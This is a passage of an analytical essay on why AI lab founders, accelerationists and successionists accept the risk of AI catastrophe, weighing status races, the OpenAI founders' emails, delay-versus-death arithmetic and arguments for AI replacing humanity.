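She switches to racing when k reaches about 2.7, although her estimate of the danger hasn't changed. Whether 2.7 is large depends on what the 100 points measure. If they measure what is at stake for everyone alive, she would have to care about her own rank almost 3% as much as about the difference between human extinction and safe success, which few people would admit to. If they measure only what she personally stands to gain or lose, 2.7 is modest, since mountaineers and racing drivers risk their lives for glory.

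The rival may have the same motive and race too. Even if the risk stays at 10%, each now has only a 50% chance of coming first, so the hoped-for gains in status cancel out and each expects 90. If both had kept to the unhurried pace, each would have had the same chance of coming first and expected 95.

### Contests in the laboratory

Rewarding people by rank can make a bad gamble attractive. Suppose ten people compete for one prize for the highest score, and nine of them choose a safe option worth 50 points. If the tenth does the same, she has a 10% chance of winning the tie. She could instead take a gamble with a 20% chance of 60 points and otherwise nothing. The gamble averages 12 points, but it doubles her chance of the prize. If nine of the ten won prizes, the same gamble would cut her chance from 90% to 20%.

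*Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) describes an experiment that varied the proportion of winners. People took more risk when fewer of them could win.

A contestant's position also matters. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) describes an experiment in which two people chose simultaneously between a safe and a risky strategy. In theory, the best choice depends on the size of any lead and on whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. The subjects mostly behaved as predicted.

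Whether the leader should gamble depends on how closely her gamble is linked to her rival's. Suppose the trailing player takes a gamble that changes her score by an amount drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the leader's lead. The leader loses 16% of the time if she plays safe and 24% of the time if she takes a separate gamble of the same kind, so she should play safe. But if both gambles always turn out the same way, she can copy her rival and be certain of keeping her lead. AI companies use similar methods, and a shortcut that works for one will often work for another. A leading lab might therefore copy a rival's reckless shortcut to protect its lead.

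Professional weightlifters show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can measure the risk they choose separately from how well they lift. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found in 2012 that the lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those far behind took less.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) review earlier experiments and conclude that competition often encourages risk-taking, especially when the chance of winning is low or the winner takes most of the reward. They add that the effect varies with the rules, the contestants' gender and their earlier results. In their own experiment, subjects chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

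These experiments are weaker evidence about status than they appear. The contestants wanted to rank highly at least partly because the experimenters paid them for it, so their choices show how people respond to rank-based pay. Contestants who gambled and failed also lost only their own prizes, and no laboratory experiment can reproduce the risk that an AI lab gambling with superintelligence kills its rivals and everyone else.

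### States and founders

Governments also compete for rank. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon estimated each country's standing from the diplomats other countries sent there and compared it with the country's material power. Countries whose standing fell short of their power were more likely to start armed conflicts. This is a correlation, and a government that starts a war may want territory as well as respect.

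Prestige can also be useful to a government. In a meeting taped in November 1962, President Kennedy told James Webb, the head of NASA, that he was not that interested in space. He thought the moon program was worth its cost because the Soviet Union had turned the space race into a test of the two political systems. A president who wanted to win an AI race for this reason would be seeking status for the influence it brings.

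Jones's suggestion that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than other people has some support, though perhaps not in the sense he meant. In *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (2013), Håkan Holm, Sonja Opper and Victor Nee compared 700 chief executives in China's Yangzi delta with 200 other people. The executives were no more willing to take ordinary gambles, but they were more willing to accept the uncertainty of competing with other people or trusting them. If AI founders are similar, they may be unusually willing to compete without being unusually fond of danger. However, the executives ran ordinary businesses and were not choosing a risk for humanity.

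### The founders of OpenAI

Much of the public evidence about AI leaders' motives comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped to found in 2015 and left in 2018. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a California jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and that Musk said he would appeal. The case made years of private emails and notes public, though the verdict did not settle what anyone's motives were.

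OpenAI's founders were worried about Google before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer quotes him in *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

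Much of this fear centered on Hassabis. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, told Musk that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes her message and Musk's reply that he doubted he could meaningfully slow him.

Taken at face value, these emails are about what a rival would do with AGI, which is a reason other than status to want to win. The published messages contain little evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule the world, but the founders may have sincerely believed he did.

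Rivalry also affected how Musk thought OpenAI should be organized. In a December 2016 email, he told associates that making it a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because DeepMind was moving fast and OpenAI's "sense of urgency is not as high". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the email among the trial exhibits. A year earlier, Altman had written in a draft of the launch announcement that freedom from financial obligations would let the lab concentrate on benefiting people.

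The clearest sign of a status motive comes from the 2017 negotiations over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but added that this would change quickly and that he would be comfortable with a quarter of the influence on a large board. Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever replied a week later that absolute control seemed extremely important to Musk. They recalled him saying that he hated being a chief executive but needed the job so that everyone would know he was in charge, which he would not have needed if he wanted only to steer the technology.

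Brockman and Sutskever pointed out in an email to Musk and Altman that the founders had set out to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" by Hassabis, and were now designing a company that could make Musk a dictator. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

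Brockman felt competitive too. In November 2017 he wrote in his journal that if OpenAI raised the money it needed, it would have shown Musk that "we can outperform him even at something he's great at", meaning fundraising. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes the passage at length. The court file also contains an undated note, quoted by PC Gamer. It is uncertain who wrote it, but the writer felt they had to "get there first" and thought that being "the Kings of AI" would be "not so bad".

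At the trial, each side accused the other of wanting control. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's concern about safety grew whenever someone else was in charge. Altman testified about a conversation over who would inherit control of the company, in which Musk suggested his own children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk testified that xAI would probably not be the first company to reach AGI, as Robertson (2026) noted in The Verge's live coverage. He still runs xAI, so he must value something besides coming first, unless he was playing down his ambitions for the jury.

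### Other explanations

Most of the behavior in these documents has at least one explanation that doesn't involve status. According to OpenAI, Musk said he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past, and wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. Brockman and Sutskever doubted that a nonprofit could pay for the computers they needed. ABC News reported that Russell testified that the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead. That would give even someone who doesn't care about status a reason to want to be first.

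Brockman also rejected winning regardless of the consequences. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race. He called this a "better red than dead" outlook, the reverse of the Cold War slogan that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang quoted.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish during its court fight with Musk, and Musk's lawyers chose which parts of Brockman's journal to quote. The founders wrote these emails and journal entries between 2015 and 2018, when OpenAI was small, and their motives may have changed since. Most of the messages are about who should run a company. They support the view that personal rivalry shaped who controls AI, but none of those described here shows a founder accepting a higher probability of catastrophe for the sake of status.

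### When restraint brings status

People can also gain status by being careful, if the people they want to impress admire caution. Musk wrote in 2015 that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract talented researchers. In his draft, he admitted that the pay was low and appealed to the lab's goal and structure instead. Brockman later called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool.

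In the earlier example, suppose the head of the lab gains 5 points of status for holding back and none for coming first. Holding back is then worth 0.95 × 105, or 99.75, and her threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%. The status reward encourages real caution only if her admirers can tell it from a show of caution. Brockman drew this distinction when he told Musk that OpenAI should put increasing effort into safety instead of the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions.

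## What risk do accelerationists accept, and why?

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, whoever develops it, whereas a founder who wants to be first may not mind how long it takes as long as he wins. Some accelerationists think the danger is negligible, so they disagree with Hubinger and Coxon about the facts. Others think delay would cause more deaths than it prevented, and a few value growth or intelligence regardless of what happens to people. The last two groups could accept Hubinger's 10% and still want to hurry.

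### Andreessen's denial

Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He complained that people who warn of extinction cannot say what evidence would prove them wrong. He also suggested that AI developers who give such warnings are boasting about the importance of their work.

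The toaster argument doesn't address the usual worry about AI, which applies even if AI isn't alive. A chess program has no will to live, but it still captures its opponent's queen. Other accelerationists also reject Andreessen's premise. Matthew Barnett, for example, expects economic pressure to produce AI agents with complex preferences.

Four months later, Andreessen (2023) made a moral argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". He described a campaign against technology that goes by names including "existential risk" and the precautionary principle, and said he believed "in risk, in leaps into the unknown". He didn't say what probability of catastrophe he would accept, and he would have no need to if he thought the danger was imaginary.

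Fortune (2023) responded by asking about the lives that AI might end. Anyone who thinks the danger is real has to answer that question, because if holding back an AI that would have saved people is murder, it is hard to see why releasing one that kills people would be any better.

### Verdon's effective accelerationism

Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes @BasedBeffJezos, the online name of Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Verdon describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems. On this view, the best thing people can do is help by building advanced AI as fast as possible. Gizmodo describes a more economic side of the movement, the belief that capitalism and technology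 drive progress by constantly speeding each other up.

Verdon has written that e/acc has no particular allegiance to "the biological substrate". Someone who values intelligence wherever it occurs can place a high value on a world of AI without people, so C, the value of catastrophe, is far above zero. The acceptable-risk threshold was (S − R)/(S − C). With actor B's figures, where safe success (S) is worth 100 and holding back (R) is worth 80, raising C to 80 brings the threshold to 100%. Such a person would then accept any probability of human extinction. The only danger that could matter to them is that the AI might destroy humanity and then fail to last.

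Many people who use the label may not hold this view. Vox reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and that Altman told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". Neither implies a view about extinction. Andreessen wants growth for the sake of people. He calls the combination of markets and technology perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and hopes for a population of 50 billion or more.

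### Accelerationists who grant the risk

Few prominent people say openly that the danger is substantial and that developers should hurry anyway. Häggström applies the word "accelerationism" to Bostrom's paper on timing and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei's essay is mostly about dangers, including AI with the wrong goals, misuse and concentration of power. Häggström objects that Amodei still treats pushing ahead as the only option, and is especially appalled by the ending, "We have no time to lose." That line could just as well be a call to hurry with safeguards, and Amodei's later call for a slowdown suggests that his support for speed depends on what his rivals do.

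In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett (2025) agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but thinks they have "compelling reasons to accelerate AI development", mainly because advanced AI could cure diseases and slow ageing within their lifetimes. He thinks acceleration is the more pragmatic personal choice for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%. He accepts that delay would be rational for someone who thinks the risk is high, for example 50%.

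In the discussion under the post, he put the chance that AI will kill him in the next 20 years at about 4%. He still wasn't convinced that a pause was worth it, because "if AI goes well, it will probably make life really awesome". A 4% risk spread evenly over 20 years is 0.2% a year, which is 20 times HSE's limit for the public.

In 2025, Barnett also founded the company Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Mechanize builds simulated tasks on which AI systems practise office work, starting with software engineering. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) quotes Besiroglu as wanting a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". The founders therefore have a financial interest in speed, as Andreessen does.

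### Counting the deaths from delay

Replying to a reader who favored slowing down, Barnett compared the lives a pause in AI development would lose with the lives it would save. He supposed that AI carries a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 63 million people die each year, and the number should reach 74 million by 2035, so he used an average of 68 million. If AI would have saved all of them, the pause would lose 680 million lives, or about 8.3% of the world's population. In return, everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe would fall by 1 percentage point, which is equivalent to saving about 82 million lives. Even if a two-year pause halved the risk, it would lose 136 million lives, which is still more than it would save.

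The calculation reduces to a simple rule. If only living people count, a year of delay is worthwhile when

risk removed by the delay > yearly death rate × share of deaths AI would have prevented.

With Barnett's figures, the right-hand side is 0.83% × 1, so each year of delay has to remove at least 0.83 percentage points of risk to break even. The reader accepted a threshold of around 1 percentage point a year but expected a pause to reduce risk by notably more than that.

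The rule slightly overstates what a pause must achieve when the risk is high, because the people who die during the pause might have died in a catastrophe anyway. The next table corrects for this by giving the chance that a person alive today survives both the pause and the launch. It keeps Barnett's assumptions that 8.3% of people die during a ten-year pause and that AI would have saved them all.

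| Risk now | Risk after a ten-year pause | Chance of surviving without the pause | Chance of surviving with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 98% | 91% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 85% | 85% |
| 30% | 15% | 70% | 78% |
| 30% | 25% | 70% | 69% |

If a ten-year pause halves the risk, the two choices are equally good when the risk starts at about 15%. Barnett does not explain how he reached his own figure of 15%, so the match may be a coincidence. The last two rows matter more because they show that two people with the same values can agree that the risk is 30% and still want opposite policies, if one expects the pause to remove 15 percentage points and the other expects it to remove 5.

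### How much risk does a year remove?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that engineers made cars and planes safe by using them, noticing problems and fixing the next version. They believe OpenAI made its models more controllable in the same way, from GPT-1 to GPT-5. They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, it would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. Developers could keep finding and correcting faults during that stage. If safety comes mainly from building and releasing systems, pausing removes little risk.

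They were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that once an AI is powerful enough to defeat humanity, every safeguard has to work on the first try. The progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 can't settle this, because none of those models could have defeated humanity if the fixes had failed. The Mechanize argument is also stronger against stopping than against slowing down. If developers learn from each version, longer gaps between versions give them more time to find faults before the next one.

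The break-even point also depends on the other inputs. If AI would prevent only half of deaths, it falls from 0.83 to about 0.4 points a year. The number of years each person loses matters too. Most people who die in a given year are old, and Barnett counts their deaths equally, assuming that AI would greatly extend their lives. If AI instead gave each of them only 10 more years, while a catastrophe took 40 years from the average person, a year of delay would be worthwhile if it removed about 0.2 points of risk.

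For an individual, the result depends on age. The reader was in his mid-twenties, and Barnett told him that a typical 25-year-old American man has a 4.3% chance of dying before he turns 45. The reader then estimated his own risk at 1.5% to 3%, with at most 1 percentage point coming from chronic illness, where he thought AI would help a lot. He put his chance of dying because of AI above 4%, so slowing down seemed better for him. Barnett asked whether he had any old relatives he cared about.

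### People not yet born

All these figures leave out future generations. For someone who thinks humanity's future matters nine times as much as everyone now alive, a catastrophe is ten times as bad, and the break-even point falls from 0.83 points a year to 0.083. Many supporters of delay give the future far more weight than that.

Barnett argues that advocates of delay are wrong to treat AI like an asteroid. An asteroid could end civilization for good, but AI systems that killed everyone might build a civilization of their own. To justify delay, an impartial utilitarian, who counts all well-being equally, would have to show that such a future would be worth less than a human one. Barnett finds that they rarely try to show this. He thinks the AI future could be much better or much worse, and that nobody has grounds to assume either.

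This answer makes the calculation very sensitive to small differences in how good the AI future would be. Suppose the future matters a million times as much as the present population. If the AI future is on average even 1% worse than the human one, losing humanity's future is a loss 10,000 times as large as losing everyone alive today, and the 680 million deaths hardly affect the result. If it is 1% better, the loss becomes a gain of the same size. Barnett's case for speed avoids this problem only by relying on the interests of living people, as he does when he turns to medicine. He says his concern for particular people, such as his family and friends, also inclines him against a pause.

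He suspects that most people care little about the species as such. In his thought experiment, people choose between 100 years of utopia, after which humanity dies out painlessly and aliens take over, and two hellish years, after which new humans replace everyone. He expects most people to choose the utopia. But a person could make that choice and still care a good deal about human survival, because under the alternative everyone would lose 98 years of life and be miserable for the remaining two.

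### Consent and irreversibility

An accelerationist can reply to Häggström's demand for consent that nobody asked the sick whether they would agree to a delay. Bostrom makes a related point when he writes that the choice is between "different risky trajectories", with no safe option. That is a fair answer to anyone who ignores deaths from disease. But the sick don't necessarily have the same complaint as people whom AI might kill, since most people see a difference between killing someone and failing to develop a cure in time. Andreessen assumes there is no such difference when he talks of murder.

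The calculation also involves weighing one person's gain against another's loss. The people who die because of delay are mostly old, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill young and old alike. A vote would be one way to decide whose interests should prevail, but the Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that accelerationists would lose.

Critics of speed also point out that humanity can end a pause but can't undo extinction. A pause is just as final for the people who die during it, but the survivors can change their plans if they learn something.

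Suppose experts think AI is equally likely to carry no risk or a 20% risk, and that ten years of work would halve the risk if it exists. At Barnett's death rate, a person alive today has a 90% chance of surviving an immediate launch and an 87% chance of surviving a launch after a fixed ten-year pause. Now suppose one year of research would reveal whether the risk exists. If everyone waits that year, and waits another nine only if the risk is real, the chance rises to 91%, a gain of about 1 point over an immediate launch, or some 70 million lives. This gain depends on researchers being able to measure the risk, which Russell doubted anyone knows how to do, and on governments lifting the pause if the research finds no risk.

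### Cures from narrower systems

A pause would cause far fewer deaths if it applied only to the most dangerous systems. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. In the discussion of *The costs of caution*, an essay about the harms of slowing AI, one commenter argued that caution about large language models needn't delay medical research that uses other kinds of AI. Another replied that narrow systems can be dangerous too, since one as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language would already threaten civilization.

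Mechanize founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) doubt that narrow AI systems would deliver the cures. In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, they argue that the world economy is too small to support radically better medicine. No amount of medical research could have produced an MRI scanner in 1925, because the scanner needed liquid helium from industrial plants, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it remained largely a laboratory curiosity until wartime investment made mass production possible in the 1940s. They conclude that treatments such as repairing cells one molecule at a time will need entire new industries, which AI workers throughout the economy would have to build.

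If accelerationists are right, the benefits come from the same broad, independent AI systems that worry their critics. But their examples include MRI scanners and antibiotics, which were developed without any AI. These examples suggest that narrow tools would be slower, not that they would fail, so critics can accept the history and still prefer the slower route. The need for new industries doesn't reduce the delay a pause would cause, though. Even if cures arrive 20 years after the AI does, pausing AI for a year delays them by a year, unless the industries can grow during the pause.

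### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He shared Andreessen's view that delaying technology usually does great harm, but made an exception for superintelligent AI because it could displace humanity. He proposed defensive accelerationism, or "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

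Better medicine could reduce the number of people who die waiting for AI, and stronger defences could limit the damage from a badly behaved AI or a person misusing one. It is less clear how much those defences would help against an AI far more capable than the people who designed them. Defensive technologies are also hard to separate from offensive ones, because a system that designs vaccines may be able to design viruses.

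In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin suggested that, besides building defences, the world should have the ability to cut its available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two at a critical moment. At Barnett's death rate, a two-year pause would have to reduce risk by about 1.7 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than died because of the delay. The required reduction would be smaller if defensive medicine had already lowered the death rate.

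## Why do some people accept AI replacing humanity?

Successionists think AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or even good, at least if the AI were a worthy successor. They can believe everything Coxon and Hubinger say about the danger and still be much less troubled by it. Accelerationists who want cures sooner, by contrast, still count human extinction as a disaster.

### Varieties of successionism

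The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the view its name, which covers people who disagree about a good deal. Some believe only that replacement is inevitable, and may regret it. Others think humanity would do nothing wrong by allowing it. Those who go furthest think replacement would be better than a future in which humans remain.

People also mean different things by AI replacing humanity. Humans might hand control of the world to AI and live comfortably under its care. They might have fewer children in each generation until nobody was left. Or AI might kill them all. Someone could look forward to the first outcome and be as horrified by the third as anyone else.

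People who accept replacement disagree about which AI would be an acceptable successor. Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, values intelligence itself. Others insist that the successor be conscious, meaning that it has experiences, and some add that its life must go well. On these stricter views, unconscious machines would be worth no more than rocks, even if they filled a galaxy.

Transhumanists hold a related view. According to Vox, they want to improve people with longer lives, better minds and eventually mind uploading, so that some version of humanity continues. Posthumanists want descendants that are no longer human at all.

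### From Butler to de Garis

In "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat us kindly, but he ended the letter by calling, perhaps not quite seriously, for war to the death against them.

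The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, but welcomed it. He later wrote that he was less alarmed than many because he thought of future machines as our offspring, "ourselves in more potent form". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in a 1994 *Scientific American* article that robots would inherit the earth, but that they would be our children.

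Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, thought people would fight over whether to build machines that could replace humanity. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he divided them into "Cosmists", who would build godlike machines even at the risk of human extinction, and "Terrans", who would go to war to prevent it. He expected billions of deaths. Their war would be an extreme case of people who agree on a danger but disagree about whether to accept it.

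### Sutton, Faggella and Verdon

Richard Sutton is probably the most eminent person who now accepts AI replacing humanity. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by reward. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI or to AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. He reasoned that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide to stop developing AI; that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level; and that over time the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

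Each step is a prediction, and some are less certain than others. Governments that disagree on most things have still agreed to limit nuclear testing. The most intelligent people don't run the world, although the gap between them and everyone else is small compared with the gap Sutton expects between AI and humans.

None of this shows that succession would be good. Sutton's argument that it would be relies on comparing AI to children. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an October 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, quotes him as saying that we guide and teach our children, but "ultimately, they grow into their own beings", and that AI will be no different.

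Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has organized symposia on what he calls a "worthy successor". According to a press report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an AI so powerful and wise that people would be glad to let it decide the future of life in their place. At a symposium in New York in September 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He thought people should consider letting AI carry the flame if it could take it much further, to kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine. He didn't want to tie morality to humans, or "to 23 chromosomes", forever.

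Faggella's definition sets a demanding standard. Someone who accepts it but doubts that today's developers are on course to meet it would have reason to slow them down.

Verdon's standard is much easier to meet. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Verdon starts from a theory in physics about how matter organizes itself to capture energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). He claims that the universe favors futures in which matter does more of this, and that people should help the process along. But a tendency in nature is not in itself a reason to assist it. Bodies tend to age, for example, and that is no reason to make them age faster. A forest fire also turns a lot of energy into entropy, so the theory would need some further idea of value to explain why a civilization is better than a fire.

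### Larry Page and Elon Musk

The best-known dispute about AI replacing humanity took place at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, which draws on a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, reports that the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Google co-founder Larry Page arguing there that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. When Musk objected, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favors his own species as a racist favors his own race. Musk has often retold the story and gives it as one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI.

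The story reached the public through Musk and Tegmark, and Page doesn't seem to have published his own version. Musk later competed with Google, and he has funded the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads. In Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, the quarrel takes place at a birthday party in 2013. The accounts broadly agree on the substance, but a remark made in a heated argument late in the evening may not be a considered position.

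According to Tegmark, Page also believed that things would almost certainly turn out well if people left digital minds free. If so, he and Musk disagreed about facts as well as values. Page may have been picturing wise machines and grateful humans, while Musk was picturing the death of everyone he knew. Their argument at a party mattered because Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave Page some power to act on his opinion. He stopped running Google's parent company in 2019 but remains one of its controlling shareholders.

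### Raising the threshold from 20% to 50%

Actor B values safe success at 100 and holding back at 80. If a world without humans is worth nothing to B, the acceptable-risk threshold is 20%. Now suppose B decides that an AI-only world would be worth 60. With a probability p of catastrophe, going ahead is worth

p × 60 + (1 − p) × 100 = 100 − 40p.

This is more than 80 as long as p is below 50%, so B will accept a risk of failure up to that level. Success still gains B 20 points over holding back, but failure now loses B only 20 points instead of 80.

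If everyone agrees that the risk is 30%, going ahead is worth 70 to the old B, who holds back, and 88 to the new B, who proceeds. If B valued replacement at 80, B would accept any risk. Above 100, B would prefer replacement to safe success and would not consider replacement a catastrophe.

Someone who believes that replacement is inevitable sees less value in holding back. If AI will replace humanity within fifty years whatever B does, then holding back gains only some of those fifty years. Kulveit quotes a similar view from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, who wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Good evidence that governments could enforce a ban should change the mind of someone who reasons this way, but it would make no difference to someone who thinks the successor is worth 80.

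The higher figure also requires an impersonal view of ethics. If only people alive now count, as in Bostrom's models, no number of happy machines could make up for killing them.

### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that people who care about future generations already hold most of the views needed to accept AI replacing humanity. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

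He begins with climate change. Suppose a country burns cheap fuel for its own benefit and leaves the world of 2200 much worse off. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in 2200 are not the ones who would have lived under a cleaner policy. None of them can complain that the policy made them worse off, since without it they would never have existed. Most people still think the policy is wrong. If they are right, we must have some reason to prefer a future whose inhabitants have better lives, whoever they are.

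Shiller argues that the same reasoning applies to benefits. If we shouldn't greatly harm future generations for a small gain, then we should greatly help them when it requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. He doubts that doing harm is worse than failing to help when no particular person is better or worse off either way. He adds that almost every policy with long-term effects harms somebody, so if only the harms counted, we would have to reject nearly all of these policies.

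Finally, Shiller argues that land, energy and raw materials are finite, so once artificial beings can have much better lives than people on the same resources, people are using up what those beings could use better. Shiller concludes that the "good and decent thing" would be for humanity to replace itself.

He rules out bringing this about by force or suicide, and says people may have a right to go on having children. Humanity would die out over generations, and the last people would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely admirable. None of this would justify a developer running a 30% risk of AI killing everybody next year.

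The argument also works only if we would lose little by being replaced, which is doubtful. People who want grandchildren, or want their language and town to last, would lose something that matters a great deal to them. Shiller recognizes this attachment but finds no strong justification for it.

Efficiency also doesn't require humanity to disappear. Suppose the resources that support one human life could support ten artificial lives, each twice as good. Giving all resources to artificial lives would multiply the total value by 20. If humanity kept 1% of the resources, the total would be 19.81 times today's, less than 1% below the maximum. It is hard to call extinction a small sacrifice when avoiding it would mean giving up only 1% of the gain. A strict maximizer would still want that last 1%, but Shiller's principle is supposed to appeal to people who aren't strict maximizers.

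### Successors as children

Moravec, Minsky and Sutton all call AI our children, which makes replacement sound like what happens to every generation. The comparison has some force, because parents love adopted children without sharing their genes, and many authors care at least as much about their books as about their distant descendants. At the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Sigal Samuel, who wrote Vox's report, that it was okay if humans didn't survive. The researcher's reason was that AI has learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in that sense live on.

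In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that creating constructed beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our own lives more meaningful. One of his reasons is what philosophers call the collective afterlife, which means others continuing to exist after we die. A cancer researcher who learned that everyone would die a month after her would probably find her work pointless. If artificial beings could carry on with the things people care about, they might protect that kind of meaning.

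This is a reason to create artificial offspring in addition to human ones, or as insurance in case humanity dies out, but not a reason for humanity to die out. Children take over because their parents grow old and die anyway, and parents with one talented child don't normally neglect the others. The researcher's version is weaker still, because an AI trained on human writing might resemble us as a child does, or only as a library does. Few people would accept the death of their family because its letters had been preserved.

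### Loyalty to one's own kind

Many people first respond to successionism by saying that they are human and on humanity's side. Samuel gives a more philosophical version of this response. She argues that value is always value to someone, that "we're valuable to us", and that there is no cosmic viewpoint from which to judge that the universe would be better off without people.

A successionist can answer that racists used to defend racism in much the same way. Species alone seems like a poor basis for deciding whose suffering counts. If an AI can feel pain, hurting it for fun is wrong no matter what it is made of.

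But someone can accept that answer and still be loyal to humanity. A mother who saves her own child from a fire before a stranger's isn't claiming that the stranger's child matters less. She would still be wrong to set the fire, or to push the other child back into it. This kind of partiality allows people to protect and continue their own families and communities, but not to mistreat anyone else, and people could favor humanity over AI within the same limits. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thought "Which side are you on?" would be a reasonable question for anyone who agreed with them.

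The argument that humans may keep their place doesn't settle what they would owe to millions of conscious AIs that wanted a place too. It also becomes less clear over long periods. Samuel concedes to the successionists that people won't look the same in a thousand or a million years. Someone who is content for distant descendants to have redesigned bodies and minds has to explain why an artificial descendant is different. One plausible explanation is that the people involved would have chosen each change for themselves.

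### Consent

Kulveit objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to replace humanity with AI are force and trickery. He also doubts that people alive today have the right to decide this for everyone who might come after them.

Shiller's ban on force meets part of this objection, but it also makes extinction very unlikely. If 99% of people agreed to have no children, but the remaining 1% grew in number by 1% a year, there would be 8 billion people again in about 460 years. A voluntary program would work only if nearly everyone agreed to it, including groups who consider large families a religious duty. Anyone who expects humanity to be gone within a century or two is therefore expecting it to happen by some means other than consent.

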